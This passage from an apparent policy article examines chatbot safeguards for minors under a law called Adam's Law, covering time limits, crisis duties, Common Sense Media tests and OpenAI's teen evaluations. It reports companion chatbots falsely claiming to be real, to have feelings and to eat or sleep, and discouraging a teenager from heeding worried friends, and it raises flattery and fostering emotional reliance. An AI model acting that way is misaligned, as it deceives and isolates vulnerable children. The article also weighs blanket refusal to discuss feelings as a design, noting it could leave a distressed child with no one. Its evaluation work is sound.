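A company might try to avoid the problem by refusing to discuss feelings with anyone under 18. Google comes close to this when it tells parents that Gemini is "not a person to confide in" and that children should not use it to discuss personal problems. But a refusal could leave the girl with nobody to talk to at 10 p.m., and the McBain survey that Rijo found suggests that other young people also turn to chatbots in distress. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for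 learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. Many of them may also use it for comfort, as this girl does, so the figure does not show that the problem is small.

When a child with no linked parent reaches the two-hour limit at 11 p.m., the chatbot must by default stop talking to her, even if she is upset. If she has just said that she wants to die, the company's crisis duties still apply. Because it has no parent to alert, it must give her a direct connection to a crisis line if the threat is imminent. A sensible company would keep that connection on the screen after the conversation closes. It would help if regulators confirmed that a company may let a conversation about suicide run past the limit until the child has reached a person.

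### Do the protections work?

Outside testers have examined some of the conduct that Adam's Law covers, but the Common Sense Media tests discussed here predate the current versions of the products. In September 2025 the group rated Gemini's under-13 and teen versions "High Risk". Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) says both appear to be adult versions with extra safety features.

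Gemini did better on companionship. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* reports that the version for teenagers resisted testers who tried to make it act as a companion, and reminded one of them that it had no physical body. A developer can therefore make a general-purpose chatbot discourage some kinds of attachment while other safeguards remain weak. However, Google has since replaced the underlying model.

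The group's tests of dedicated companion apps had worse results. The chatbots often claimed to be real, to have feelings and to eat or sleep. When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much she used the app, the chatbots discouraged her from listening to them. Adam's Law clearly covers the claims of feeling, but it covers this discouragement less clearly. It bans discouraging a child from taking a health or safety concern to a professional or an appropriate adult, and a worried 16-year-old friend is neither. Padilla's office had described the law as covering outputs that promote isolation from friends and family, but the enacted list doesn't separately ban them. Prosecutors would have to argue that the chatbot was encouraging emotional reliance.

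In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had added evaluations for users under 18 to its system cards, the documents in which it publishes results from testing its models. The subjects it names include self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods, but not flattery or emotional dependence, which are harder to measure because they may develop over weeks. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that the safeguards cannot guarantee that every answer will be appropriate.

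To test the new rules convincingly, researchers would follow accounts registered to users aged 14 and 16 for several weeks, some with a linked parent and some without. They would check whether the time limits worked on every device and whether a teenager could undo a parent's settings. They would also hold the same long conversations with memory on and off, and count how often the chatbot flattered the user, claimed to have feelings or invited them to rely on it. Comparing the two sets would help test OpenAI's claim that memory makes ChatGPT safer for teenagers.
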